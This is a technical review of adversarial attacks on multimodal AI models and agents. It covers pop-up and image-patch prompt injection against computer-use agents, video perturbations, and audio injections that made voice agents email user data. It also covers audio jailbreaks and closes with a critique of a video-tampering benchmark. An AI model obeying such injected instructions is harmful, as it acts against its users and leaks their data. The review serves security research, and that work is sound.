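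Pop-ups cut the average share of tasks completed by about half, from 35% to 18%, but the effect varied widely. Without pop-ups, agents that received only screenshots completed just 6% to 22% of the desktop tasks, so their rates could not fall far. The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a screenshot with numbered elements and a text description of the screen, fell from 58% to 10%. On the web tasks, completion rates fell only from 49–64% to 43–49%. Many of these tasks take few steps. The researchers also ignored clicks on pop-ups instead of sending the agent to a harmful page, so real pop-ups could do more damage.

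In the default attack, the attacker knew the user's request and repeated it in the pop-up. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the click rate fell from 93% to 54% for a GPT-4 Turbo agent that used only screenshots, and from 62% to 8% for a GPT-4o web agent. With a fake virus alert instead, the click rate was 90% for the first agent and 1% for the second. The 86% average is therefore closer to a worst case than to what an advertiser who knew nothing about the user could achieve.

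Agents with numbered elements also received a hidden text description of the pop-up, so their results do not come from the image alone. Leaving that description empty lowered the click rate from 92% to 68% on the desktop and from 62% to 43% on the web. The image was evidently enough to cause many of the clicks.

### Image patches that contain a program

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that alters part of a desktop background or social media picture without adding readable words. The alteration is designed to make the agent write one of two harmful programs, which the agent's software then executes. One program exhausts the computer's memory, and the other opens an unwanted website. An agent is very unlikely to write exactly these programs in response to a normal screenshot, so the baseline success rate without the attack is practically zero.

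The attack needs the gradients of the agent's model, in this case an open Llama 3.2 Vision model. The patch covered about a seventh of the screen. A patch computed for one request and one screen always worked on that pair, but never on a new screen. Patches optimised over 12 requests and 12 screens together succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases on 12 new requests and 12 new screens. The rate depended on the program and on how much randomness the agent used in choosing its words. When the agent first had to navigate to the website on its own, these patches succeeded on new screens in 38% to 67% of cases.

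One patch worked on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision because the researchers had optimised it for all three. It largely failed on a fourth, closely related version that they had not included in the optimisation.

Making a model write the attacker's words is easier than causing damage. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested optimised patches on open agents in 600 cases and measured success at three points between the model's output and its effect on the computer. The success rate was 84.5% at the first point, 47.0% at the second and 20.3% for the whole chain.

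The main agent tests differ in what they count as success:

| Attack | Gradients needed | Test | Performance without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a listing (Wu and colleagues) | No | 200 web tasks, GPT-4o | Tasks a GPT-4V agent had completed | 40% of tasks |
| Photograph and open captioner (Wu and colleagues) | Yes, the captioner's | Same | Same | 31% of tasks |
| Photograph computed on CLIP (Wu and colleagues) | Yes, the surrogates' | Same | Same | 10% to 19% of tasks |
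| Pop-ups, screenshots only (Zhang, Yu and Yang) | No | 50 desktop tasks, five models | 6% to 22% completed | 80% to 100% of steps |
| Pop-ups, numbered elements (Zhang, Yu and Yang) | No | Same | 6% to 58% completed | 89% to 95% of steps |
| Pop-ups, numbered elements (Zhang, Yu and Yang) | No | 72 web tasks, five models | 49% to 64% completed | 62% to 78% of steps |
| Patch with a program (Aichberger and colleagues) | Yes, the agent's | 12 new requests on 12 new screens | Practically zero | 75% to 100% of outputs |

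### Whether newer models resist better

Two comparisons suggest that newer models resist a fixed attack better. Wu and colleagues' captioner attack succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-4V and 31% on GPT-4o. They guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. In the surgical study, text throughout the clip lowered accuracy by 52 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But pop-ups fooled the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost equally often. The newest model in these comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was released in 2025.

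Attack success rates from different studies cannot establish a trend, because the attacks and standards differ. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested 306 cases on five platforms and found success rates of up to 51% for agents that control a whole computer and up to 100% for agents that work in a browser. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of web agents, used pop-ups only as a comparison for its own method and reported success rates between about 4% and 29% for them. A different benchmark with the same name, *MIRAGE* (2026), found all five of its phone agents vulnerable across ten apps. It has no baseline on untampered input, so some of the apparent successes may be ordinary mistakes. The realism of the injected content did not predict whether an attack succeeded.

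The highest recent success rates come from attackers who adapt to a defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, whose buttons lead to a harmful page or download. The attacker knows how the agent's defence works and can revise the pop-up over up to ten rounds of feedback, without using gradients. An attack counts as successful only if the agent takes the harmful step, such as starting the download or typing into a fake sign-in form. On average, 91.87% of attacks succeeded against defended agents that used only screenshots, and 91.99% against those that also received a list of page elements.

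These figures are not directly comparable with the 86% from 2024. People would normally recognise and ignore the earlier pop-ups, but even a careful person might click on a familiar request to sign in. The newer attackers also had several attempts. On the other hand, their attacks succeeded with a click alone only when the button started a download, while the fake sign-in and permission pages required a further step from the agent. Fixed attacks have become less effective on some newer models, but there is no sign yet that newer models are harder to attack for someone who can observe the defence and try again.

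## Attack experiments on video and audio

Attacks and defences designed for images do not automatically work on video. Most attacks on video still rely on gradients and surrogate models, and those that transfer to closed models have so far done moderate damage. Simply editing a visible clip into a video worked better in tests on older open models, which rarely mentioned the clip in their summaries.

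### What video adds for an attacker

A six-minute video at 25 frames per second has 9,000 frames. At 300 steps per image, as in M-Attack, altering every frame would take 2.7 million steps. An attacker could alter fewer frames, but different models sample different frames, so an attacker who doesn't know how the target samples has to alter nearly the whole video.

Motion can also expose a perturbation. A pattern that nobody notices in a photograph may flicker if it changes from frame to frame, and one that stays still while the scene moves may look like dirt on the lens. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, measure how well a perturbation follows the motion:

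$$\text{NFC}=1-\frac{\|W(\delta_{t-1})-\delta_t\|_2}{\|\delta_t\|_2}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the perturbation in frame $t$, and $W$ shifts the previous frame's perturbation along with the moving scene. A perturbation that moves perfectly with the scene scores 1. The paper's own attack scored 0.84, random noise −0.53, and two earlier attacks, AnyAttack and GCMA, −4.07 and −5.99. The last two scores are odd because a perturbation of roughly constant size should not score much below −1. Either the strength of these perturbations varied greatly between frames or the calculation suits these attacks badly. The score also does not measure whether human viewers notice the pattern.

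Many video models also average visual vectors over several frames to save computation, which can wash a perturbation out. If $v_t$ is the vector of frame $t$ and $d_t$ the change that the attack causes in it, the average over $k$ frames is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}(v_t+d_t)=\bar v+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}d_t$$

With 16 frames, an attack on a single frame keeps a sixteenth of its effect. An attack that alters all 16 frames but pushes their vectors in unrelated directions keeps about a quarter. An attack keeps its full effect only if it pushes every frame's vector in the same direction.

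### A network that generates the perturbation

CAVALRY-V avoids the cost of optimising each frame by training a network to produce perturbations. Once trained, the network handles up to 300 frames in one pass and a video of several minutes within seconds. The training objective, which the attacker maximises, has three parts:

$$L=\lambda_1 L_{\text{sem}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{vis}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{aux}}$$

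The first part grows as the surrogate model assigns less probability to the correct answer. The second measures how far the perturbation moves the output of the surrogate's vision encoder, and the third does the same for an adversarially trained image classifier. The surrogate was InternVL2.5-1B, a small open model. The network trained first on captioned images for 1.4 million steps, then on questions about images, and finally on batches of frames from the same video, which taught it to produce perturbations that are consistent over time.

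Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on seven models at 16/255, with questions about videos of between 30 seconds and six minutes. A language model scored the answers, so lower scores mean a more damaging attack:

| Model | No attack | GCMA | Best earlier attack | CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
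| Aria | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.48 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.88 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

CAVALRY-V lowered scores by about 10% on average. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is how much larger this fall was than the fall under the best earlier attack. On GPT-4.1 mini, the two attacks were nearly equal, with CAVALRY-V lowering the score by 0.18 points and the earlier attack by 0.17. GCMA, an older attack that barely affected the open models, lowered Gemini's score by 0.11 points, over half of CAVALRY-V's effect. Part of the damage to Gemini may therefore come from sensitivity to almost any kind of noise.

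Some questions can be answered without the video. In one example, the attacked model mistook a Mercedes for a Fiat but still described non-Newtonian fluids correctly, because it could answer from general knowledge. The average fall therefore probably understates the damage to answers that depend on the video.

### An attack without knowledge of the task

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, assume an attacker who knows only which public video encoder a developer started from. The attacker does not know the task, the training data or the rest of the model, and sends it no queries. Their attack, called TVA, maximises the sum of three terms. The first moves the encoder's output away from its original value. The second compares each frame's vectors before and after the change with those of other frames. The third drives the vectors of neighbouring frames apart:

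$$L_{\text{TC}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(1-\cos(z_t,\,z_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the vector of altered frame $t$, and $T$ is the number of frames.

They first attacked four specialised systems that find when an action starts and ends in a video. At 8/255 and with only four steps, the average precision of the three systems that use the public encoder unchanged fell from about 50% to below 1%. Fine-tuning the encoder gave the fourth system little protection, as its average precision fell from 53% to about 4%. Leaving out the temporal term weakened the attack only slightly, raising the average precision of the four systems from 3.3% to 4.0%. Without the comparison between frames, it rose to 9.9%.

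An attack on a multimodal model counts as successful if it turns a correct answer to a multiple-choice question into a wrong one. TVA changed 42% of Video-LLaVA's correct answers across 20 tasks, compared with 30% for a standard gradient attack on the same encoder. Its success rate ranged from 79% for recognising fine-grained actions to 20% for noticing that an object had changed state. On LLaVA-NeXT, TVA beat the best standard attack by only about two percentage points.

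The attack also transferred to two closed models. With the public encoder SigLIP as surrogate and a budget of 16/255, it succeeded in 48.8% of cases on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% on GPT-5 mini. These rates cover one task, action recognition, and at most 100 videos. Lu and colleagues mention them in a single sentence and give no results for random noise or other attacks on the same two models, so it is unclear how much of the effect is due to TVA's design.

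These results don't show that Gemini is far more vulnerable to TVA than to CAVALRY-V, because a 10% fall in an average score and a 49% share of changed answers are different measures. An attack that makes many answers slightly worse may change few multiple-choice answers, and the reverse is also possible.

### Attacking descriptions of road scenes

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, attacked models that describe driving videos. Their attack has three stages:

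1. Two multimodal models write captions for the video, and CLIP picks the three best captions and the 60 frames that match them most closely.
2. An object detector draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. In a spatial attack of up to 32/255, the method alters only these boxes, so that the frames no longer match the captions.
3. A temporal attack of up to 16/255 alters the areas where the boxes have moved between frames. It uses the public video encoder LanguageBind to make neighbouring frames less similar and to weaken the match between the video and its captions.

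They used 800 videos from BDD100K and 85 scenes from nuScenes, two collections of driving footage. Dolphins, one of the three target models, specialises in driving. The success rates in percent were:

| Model | BDD100K, spatial only | BDD100K, full attack | nuScenes, spatial only | nuScenes, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 32.6 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.0 | 84.2 | 64.7 | 96.5 |
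| Dolphins | 46.9 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 47.1 |

These rates are hard to interpret because an attack counts as successful if the descriptions before and after it share less than half their words. A correct description in different words can therefore count as a success. The researchers queried each model once with the original video and once with the altered one. Testing slightly different but harmless versions of each video would have shown how often the wording changes without an attack. The researchers also did not test whether the changed descriptions lead to wrong driving decisions.

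Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that specialised training may have made Dolphins more robust. The model's fixed phrasing is another possible explanation, because if a model begins every answer with much the same words, its descriptions will overlap even when their meaning changes.

The paper attributes the full attack's higher success rate to the disruption of motion. But the temporal stage also adds 20 steps, a second surrogate model and more perturbation, which lowered the structural similarity between original and altered frames on BDD100K from 0.93 to 0.82. Ordinary PGD, which has no component for motion, succeeded in 47.2% of cases on Video-LLaVA, compared with 32.6% for the spatial stage. The temporal term contributed little to TVA, so the extra perturbation and the second surrogate may explain much of the gain.

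### Making the model answer at length

*VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack meant to exhaust computing resources. A driving system may use a multimodal model to decide whether the driver needs to take over, with a simple "yes" or "no" as the intended output. If the model generates hundreds of words instead, it occupies the hardware and delays the decision.

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute a small square patch, which then replaces the same corner of every frame. The optimisation raises the probability of a long, repetitive text and lowers the probability of both a short answer such as "yes" and the token that ends the answer. The attacker computes the patch once on public videos and can then reuse it in new ones.

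The patch works partly because it is the same in every frame, so averaging does not remove it. In a test on Qwen3-VL, answers averaged 172.6 tokens with the patch but stayed at 2.0 tokens with a faint additive perturbation. Tang and colleagues go too far in concluding that language models are highly robust to subtle pixel changes, since Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar misled Qwen3-VL on over a third of their videos with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. Their attack computes a separate perturbation for each video, whereas VidDoS searches for one pattern that works on all videos.

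The main experiment used three open models and three collections of videos, two of them from driving, with answers capped at 512 tokens. The paper's abstract claims that answers became more than 205 times as long. In the table, the last column divides the average length under attack by the average length without it:

| Videos | Model | Tokens, no attack | Tokens, attack | Stated ratio | Ratio of averages |
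|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDDX | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 28.40 | 333.50 | 67.13 | 11.7 |
| BDDX | Qwen3-VL | 2.00 | 394.60 | 197.30 | 197.3 |
| BDDX | Video-LLaVA | 2.00 | 411.45 | 205.73 | 205.7 |
| VideoSimpleQA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 89.40 | 352.15 | 6.52 | 3.9 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Qwen3-VL | 28.95 | 169.55 | 30.61 | 5.9 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Video-LLaVA | 30.65 | 462.55 | 17.92 | 15.1 |
| D²-City | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 3.00 | 163.80 | 54.60 | 54.6 |
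| D²-City | Qwen3-VL | 2.00 | 254.80 | 127.40 | 127.4 |
| D²-City | Video-LLaVA | 2.00 | 233.60 | 116.80 | 116.8 |

Four of the nine stated ratios do not match the token counts. Tang and colleagues may have computed a ratio for each video and averaged the results, in which case a few very short original answers could inflate the average. The mismatches all occur where the original answers averaged more than 28 tokens, so their lengths could vary widely. The paper also gives random noise a ratio of 5.15 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video on BDDX, although the average answer grew only from 28.40 to 31.35 tokens.

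The ratio of 205 matches its token counts, but it is this high because the original answer was only two tokens long. Under the 512-token cap, the largest possible ratio for such an answer is 256. A product that needs only "yes" or "no" could cap its answers at a few tokens and prevent most of the delay.

The paper also reports that the attack made answers take over 15 times as long, but in its table 15.41 is the added delay in seconds for Qwen3-VL on BDDX. The answer took 15.57 seconds instead of 0.16, about 97 times as long, so the paper understates the effect here. It gives three different average answer lengths for Qwen3-VL on BDDX under attack: 394.6 tokens in the main results, 172.6 in the breakdown by component and 487.25 in a test of random sampling. The settings must have differed, and it is unclear which figure is typical.

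A patch trained on one set of driving videos produced 486.55 tokens on another but only 63.00 on general videos, so it depends on the kind of footage. In a simulation of continuous driving, Tang and colleagues also let delays build up. If the system makes a request every $\Delta t$ seconds and starts each one only after finishing the last, the delay of request $t$ is

$$\tau_t^{\text{total}}=\tau_t+\max\big(0,\ \tau_{t-1}^{\text{total}}-\Delta t\big)$$

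where $\tau_t$ is the time needed for that answer alone. With one request per second and 15.57 seconds per answer, the third answer would arrive about 45 seconds after its request. Tang and colleagues assume that a driver needs 2.72 seconds to regain control, so the warning would come far too late. But the calculation assumes that the system never abandons an outdated request, which a carefully designed system would do.

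### Harmful clips that summaries omit

Attackers can also edit a video without computing a perturbation. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) inserted violent, criminal or pornographic clips into 200 ordinary videos. The clips were clearly visible to people, and the researchers checked whether five open models mentioned them when describing the videos.

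In the first test, a four-second clip replaced part of the video. The models failed to mention it in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of content. Sparse sampling explains much of this, because such a short clip can fall between two sampled frames. Newer models that sample one or two frames per second would receive several frames of the clip, so these rates may not apply to them.

Two other tests put the clip in every frame, so sampling cannot be the cause. In one test, the clip played in a corner at a fifth of the frame's width and height, and the models omitted it in 76% to 98% of cases. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the compression of visual tokens, for example from a 14-by-14 grid to a 7-by-7 grid, where the corner clip covers an area equal to about two of the 49 tokens. In the other test, the clip covered the entire frame at 50% opacity, and the models still omitted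 it in 82% to 93% of cases, so small size cannot be the whole explanation.

The researchers suspect that the language model makes too little use of the encoder's output. To test this, they compared LLaVA-Video with its own vision encoder on 100 harmless videos and 100 harmful ones of each type. The two did about equally well on the harmless videos, but the full model recognised far fewer of the harmful ones, which supports their explanation for this one model. The summary tests, however, do not show whether a model that omits a clip failed to recognise it or recognised it and left it out, which matters for fixing the problem.

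In *TempJail*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the success of a jailbreak depends on both its content and how that content is spread over time in the video.

### Perturbing a waveform

A digital audio recording is a sequence of numbers that describe air pressure, and an attacker can perturb them with the same objectives and gradient methods used on the colour values of an image. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mostly surveys research that predates multimodal models. Only three of the 25 entries in its table of adversarial attacks concern large multimodal models, and two of those deal with video.

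A numerically small change to a recording can still be audible, because faint noise that loud music would hide stands out in a silent pause. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, therefore disguise the perturbation as reverberation. Their attack, AudioHijack, uses a learned filter to mix each moment of the recording with earlier moments, so the result sounds like it was recorded in a room with an echo.

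In AudioHijack, the attacker can alter a recording, such as a meeting or a song, but does not know what the user will ask about it. The attack therefore optimises the recording over many different requests and steers the model's attention towards the altered sound. The altered sound makes the model begin its answer with an instruction the attacker has chosen, which the model then treats as if it came from the user.

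Some audio models pose a further difficulty because they replace each short stretch of sound with the nearest entry from a fixed list. This step jumps between entries, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. AudioHijack swaps this step for a form of random sampling that has a gradient, so the same method works on models with and without such a list.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. The attack's average success rates on new requests were between 79% and 96% for six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing to help and misusing tools. The attack also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take actions the user had not requested, such as emailing the user's information.

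The attacker in these experiments has the weights of the target model or a closely related one. This is realistic for the commercial agents, since some providers publish models closely related to their products. The results are much weaker evidence about products for which no closely related model is public.

Perturbed recordings can also jailbreak models. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) hides the attack in harmless-sounding speech, such as a question about the weather. The attack got five multimodal models to produce forbidden content, with average success rates of 60% to 78%.

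### Playback through the air

An attacker who can submit a file or join an online meeting does not need a loudspeaker. Attacking a voice assistant across a room is harder, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the waveform. To prepare for this, the attacker can simulate many rooms and optimise the average result:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[L\big(F(h*(x+\delta)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\Big]$$

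Here $h$ describes the echoes of a room and $*$ applies them to the recording. The random crops in M-Attack serve the same purpose.

*AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested jailbreaks played aloud. On Qwen-Audio, 70% to 100% succeeded, depending on how much of the input the attacker controlled. Attacks made without simulated echoes succeeded much less often, and a larger perturbation alone did not make up for this. At three metres, success rates across eight models ranged from 30% to 70%.

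Such attacks can therefore survive playback in a room. However, these tests used the unconcealed version of the attack, so people nearby might have noticed something strange. The tests do not show that a perturbation as well hidden as AudioHijack's would survive, particularly since the room would add its own echo to the artificial one.

Some attacks add audible speech to a recording. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) inserted synthetic speech describing events that were not in the original audio, and also asked misleading questions about absent sounds. The full set of 6,500 questions misled Audio Flamingo 3 in 95.35% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 79.65%. These figures combine both methods, so they do not show how much of the effect came from the added speech.

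## MVTamperBench, a benchmark of tampered video

*MVTamperBench* (Agarwal, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 45 open models detect edits to a video. Their scores range from 0.001 to 0.879 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these models, 27 score no higher than a program that always answers "yes, someone edited this", and some of the highest scores may depend on something other than the edits.

### Five one-second edits

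Agarwal and colleagues took 3,487 videos from MVBench, an existing test of video understanding with footage of homes, television series, indoor navigation and simulated objects. They made five edited copies of each, 17,435 clips in all. Every edit affects one second in the middle of the video:

- Dropping removes the second.
- Masking covers it with a black rectangle.
- Rotation turns it upside down.
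- Substitution replaces it with a second from another video.
- Repetition plays it twice.

MVTamperBench uses one-second edits because some models' frame sampling could miss shorter ones, while edits longer than three seconds often looked like ordinary scene changes. It avoids the beginning and end of the videos because an edit there can be mistaken for a late start or an abrupt ending.

The model then answers "yes" or "no" to one question about whether the video shows any signs of tampering. The question lists corruption, blackouts, rotated frames, repeated frames and swapped frames as examples. These describe four of the five edits fairly directly, but the question doesn't mention missing frames.

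Some of these edits are cruder than those a careful intruder would make. For example, the substituted second comes from a randomly chosen video, whereas someone hiding a visit to a loading bay would use a second of empty floor filmed by the same camera.

### Scores by model and edit

The benchmark uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of edited clips that the model flags). Agarwal and colleagues computed it separately for each edit and averaged the five results. The table shows ten of the 45 models:

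| Model | Dropping | Masking | Repetition | Rotation | Substitution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA1.5-40B | 0.879 | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.880 | 0.879 | 0.879 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| MolmoE-1B | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| Aria | 0.717 | 0.738 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0.721 |
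| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.676 | 0.822 | 0.677 | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.707 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.279 | 0.544 | 0.282 | 0.374 | 0.284 | 0.352 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.020 | 0.132 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

Most of the models at the top belong to the InternVL family. All the LLaVA-OneVision models are near the bottom, including those with 72 billion parameters.

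Agarwal and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between a model's size and its overall score. They conclude that architecture and training matter more than size. But all seven models with 26 to 40 billion parameters scored at least 0.848, while the seven larger ones averaged about 0.37. Six of the seven mid-sized models are InternVL models, and three of the seven largest are LLaVA models, so this comparison mixes the effects of size and model family.

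Comparing models within a family avoids this problem, but the results are erratic. InternVL2 improved from 0.072 with 1 billion parameters to 0.721 with 8 billion and 0.873 with 26 billion. The paper also describes Qwen2-VL as improving with size, but the 2-billion-parameter version scored about 0.60, well above the 7-billion version (0.009) and the 72-billion version (0.352). VILA1.5 scored 0.508, 0.002, 0.391 and 0.879, from the smallest model to the largest. The F1 score is a simpler explanation for these swings than models losing and regaining the ability to see an upside-down picture as they get larger.

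### High scores without watching the video

Let $r$ be the share of edited clips that a model flags, and $f$ the share of untouched videos that it flags by mistake. If the test has equal numbers of both,

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r+f}$$

A program that ignores the video and answers "yes" a share $p$ of the time has $r=f=p$ and scores $2p/(1+2p)$. Its score can therefore be anything from 0, if it always answers "no", to 0.667, if it always answers "yes". A coin toss scores 0.5.

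Video-LLaVA and two of the Molmo models scored exactly 0.667 on all five edits, so they almost certainly answered "yes" to everything. The paper nevertheless credits Video-LLaVA with robust performance, and it takes Chat-UniVi-7B-v1.5's score of 0.658 as evidence that the model can handle complex manipulations. A bias toward one answer could also explain the odd results for Qwen2-VL. The smallest version would score 0.60 if it answered "yes" to 76% of both edited and unedited videos. The 7-billion-parameter version may differ mainly in that it usually answers "no".

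A score below 0.667 does not prove that a model notices nothing. A cautious model that flags 40% of the edited clips and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.571, although it would be far more useful than a program that always says "yes". Precision and recall would distinguish the two, but the results table gives only F1. From the formula one can at least work out what each score allows:

| Model | F1 | Edited clips flagged | Untouched videos flagged |
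|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.009 | Under 1% | 0% to 100% |
| InternVL2-1B | 0.072 | 4% to 7% | 0% to 100% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.456 | 30% to 59% | 0% to 100% |
| Aria | 0.721 | 56% to 100% | 0% to 77% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.847 | 73% to 100% | 0% to 36% |
| VILA1.5-40B | 0.879 | 78% to 100% | 0% to 28% |

The low ends of the two ranges go together, as do the high ends. If Aria, which scored 0.721, caught every edit, it also flagged 77% of the untouched videos. Its score is only 0.054 above that of a program that always answers "yes".

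For the best models, the difference between the two ends matters a lot in practice. A score of 0.879 for VILA1.5-40B could mean that it catches every edit but wrongly flags 28% of unedited videos, or that it catches 78% of edits and raises no false alarms. If one in every thousand videos uploaded to a website contained such an edit, the first version would raise about 280 false alarms for each edit it caught, while a moderator could trust every warning from the second.

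Some of the lowest scores may also reflect the format of the models' answers. The benchmark runs in VLMEvalKit, a public toolkit for testing multimodal models. According to its *Quickstart*, VLMEvalKit either uses a language model to extract the answer or searches the output for strings such as "Yes", "No", "A" and "B". The string search could misread replies written in full sentences.

### Whether the test is balanced

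All this arithmetic assumes one untouched video for each edited clip. Agarwal and colleagues state that they paired them in this way, but the released data has a different ratio. In the rows that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, displays, each original has five edited copies. If the researchers had scored all of these together, always answering "yes" would have earned

$$\frac{2\times5}{2\times5+1}=0.909$$

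which is higher than any model's score.

The published scores indicate that MVTamperBench used balanced test sets. It could have balanced them by comparing each kind of edit separately with the same 3,487 originals. Three models scored exactly 0.667 on every kind of edit, which is the score a model gets on a balanced set by always answering "yes".

The totals also disagree slightly. Hugging Face's *MVTamperBench Dataset* page lists 22,122 videos, or six for each of 3,687 originals rather than 3,487. It also lists 20 task files, while the paper has 19 tasks. The extra 200 originals may be left over from NTU, a collection that Agarwal and colleagues excluded for licensing reasons. This difference would hardly affect the scores, but anyone repeating the test should check which files they have.

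### Edits that fall between the sampled frames

A model can only notice an edit that reaches it. Suppose that a model takes eight frames from a 20-second video by dividing it into eight equal segments and using the frame at the centre of each. With $n$ frames and a video of length $T$, frame $i$ comes from the time

$$t_i=\Big(i-\tfrac12\Big)\frac{T}{n}$$

The fourth and fifth frames come from 8.75 and 11.25 seconds. A one-second edit at the 10-second mark falls between them, whether it starts or is centred there. If the edit is masking, rotation or substitution, the model receives the same eight frames as from the original, apart from any changes caused by saving the file again.

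When the number of frames is even, the midpoint of the video lies halfway between two sampled frames. An edit of length $d$ centred on the midpoint then appears in none of the sampled frames if $d<T/n$. For a one-second edit, this means every video longer than eight seconds with eight frames, and every video longer than 16 seconds with 16 frames. When the number of frames is odd, one frame always comes from the midpoint, so a model that takes nine frames would receive the edit in videos of any length. Placing the edit at the midpoint therefore favours some sampling methods over others for reasons unrelated to how well a model understands video.

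Dropping is even harder to detect, because the edited file contains no abnormal frames. Removing one second from the middle of the 20-second video leaves 19 seconds, and the two middle sampled frames now show moments 3.4 seconds apart in the original scene, compared with 2.4 seconds for all other neighbouring pairs. The model would have to detect the cut from a slightly larger jump in the action, which is impossible if nothing moves. Timestamps don't help, because they continue without a gap across the cut.

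Repetition poses a similar problem, because a model needs frames from both copies of the repeated second to detect it. The two copies together last two seconds, so a model whose frames are more than two seconds apart cannot receive a frame from each.

Sampling probably explains only part of the low scores. The benchmark's videos range from about three seconds to more than 20. Eight frames sampled from a four-second clip are half a second apart, and two of them fall within the edit. Qwen2-VL-7B flagged under 1% of edited clips, so unless such short clips are very rare, it must have answered "no" for many clips even though the frames it received included the edit.

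### The same score for very different edits

InternVL2.5-8B scored 0.875 on each of the five edits. The formula implies that it flagged at least 78% of the clips with a missing second and at most 29% of the originals. It therefore distinguished these clips from their originals fairly well, even though they contain no abnormal frame, and it did as well on them as on clips with an upside-down or blacked-out second.

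Agarwal and colleagues interpret these even scores as consistent robustness. It seems at least as likely that the models are detecting signs that a video was re-saved, rather than the tampering itself. Producing the edited clips required saving each video again, which may have changed its compression, resolution or frame rate. In the rows that Hugging Face displays, the originals are .webm files and the edited copies are .mp4 files, though originals elsewhere in the collection may be in other formats. The model isn't given the file name, but effects of re-saving could still show in the decoded frames, and the question mentions "corruption" as a sign of tampering.

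To test this explanation, someone could save the originals again with the same software, without editing them, and ask the models the same question. If the high-scoring models flag these copies too, they are reacting to the processing.

For models in the middle of the ranking, the differences between edits are more informative. The untouched videos are the same for each edit, so $f$ is the same as well, and the formula can be rearranged to

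$$r=(1+f)\,\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

The ratio of a model's recall on two edits therefore doesn't depend on $f$. Qwen2-VL-72B flagged masked clips 2.3 times as often as clips with a missing second, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B about seven times as often, so these models do react to how a black rectangle looks.

Neither of them did noticeably better on substitution than on dropping, even though substitution inserts a second of unrelated footage. The insertion may look like an ordinary cut to another scene. Qwen2-VL-72B scored about 0.28 on dropping, repetition and substitution, the same as it would score by saying "yes" to a random 19% of all videos, so it may not have detected any of these three edits.

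The paper attributes the strong results to closer integration between vision and language and to training in several stages. This is difficult to assess because the paper labels models inconsistently. Its comparison of architectures lists Aria among the high performers and Molmo among the moderate ones, but in the results Aria is moderate at 0.721 and two Molmo models exceed the paper's 0.8 threshold for high performers. NVLM has the same vision encoder as the top VILA model but scored below 0.6 on every edit. It is too early to draw lessons about model design from these scores until someone rules out the shortcut.

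### Longer edits, other positions and other questions

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test on eight models with longer edits and with two other questions. One question was generic: it asked about tampering, manipulation or inconsistency without naming any particular fault. The other told the model to check the video step by step first. The F1 scores were:

| Model | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 second, generic question | 1 second, step by step |
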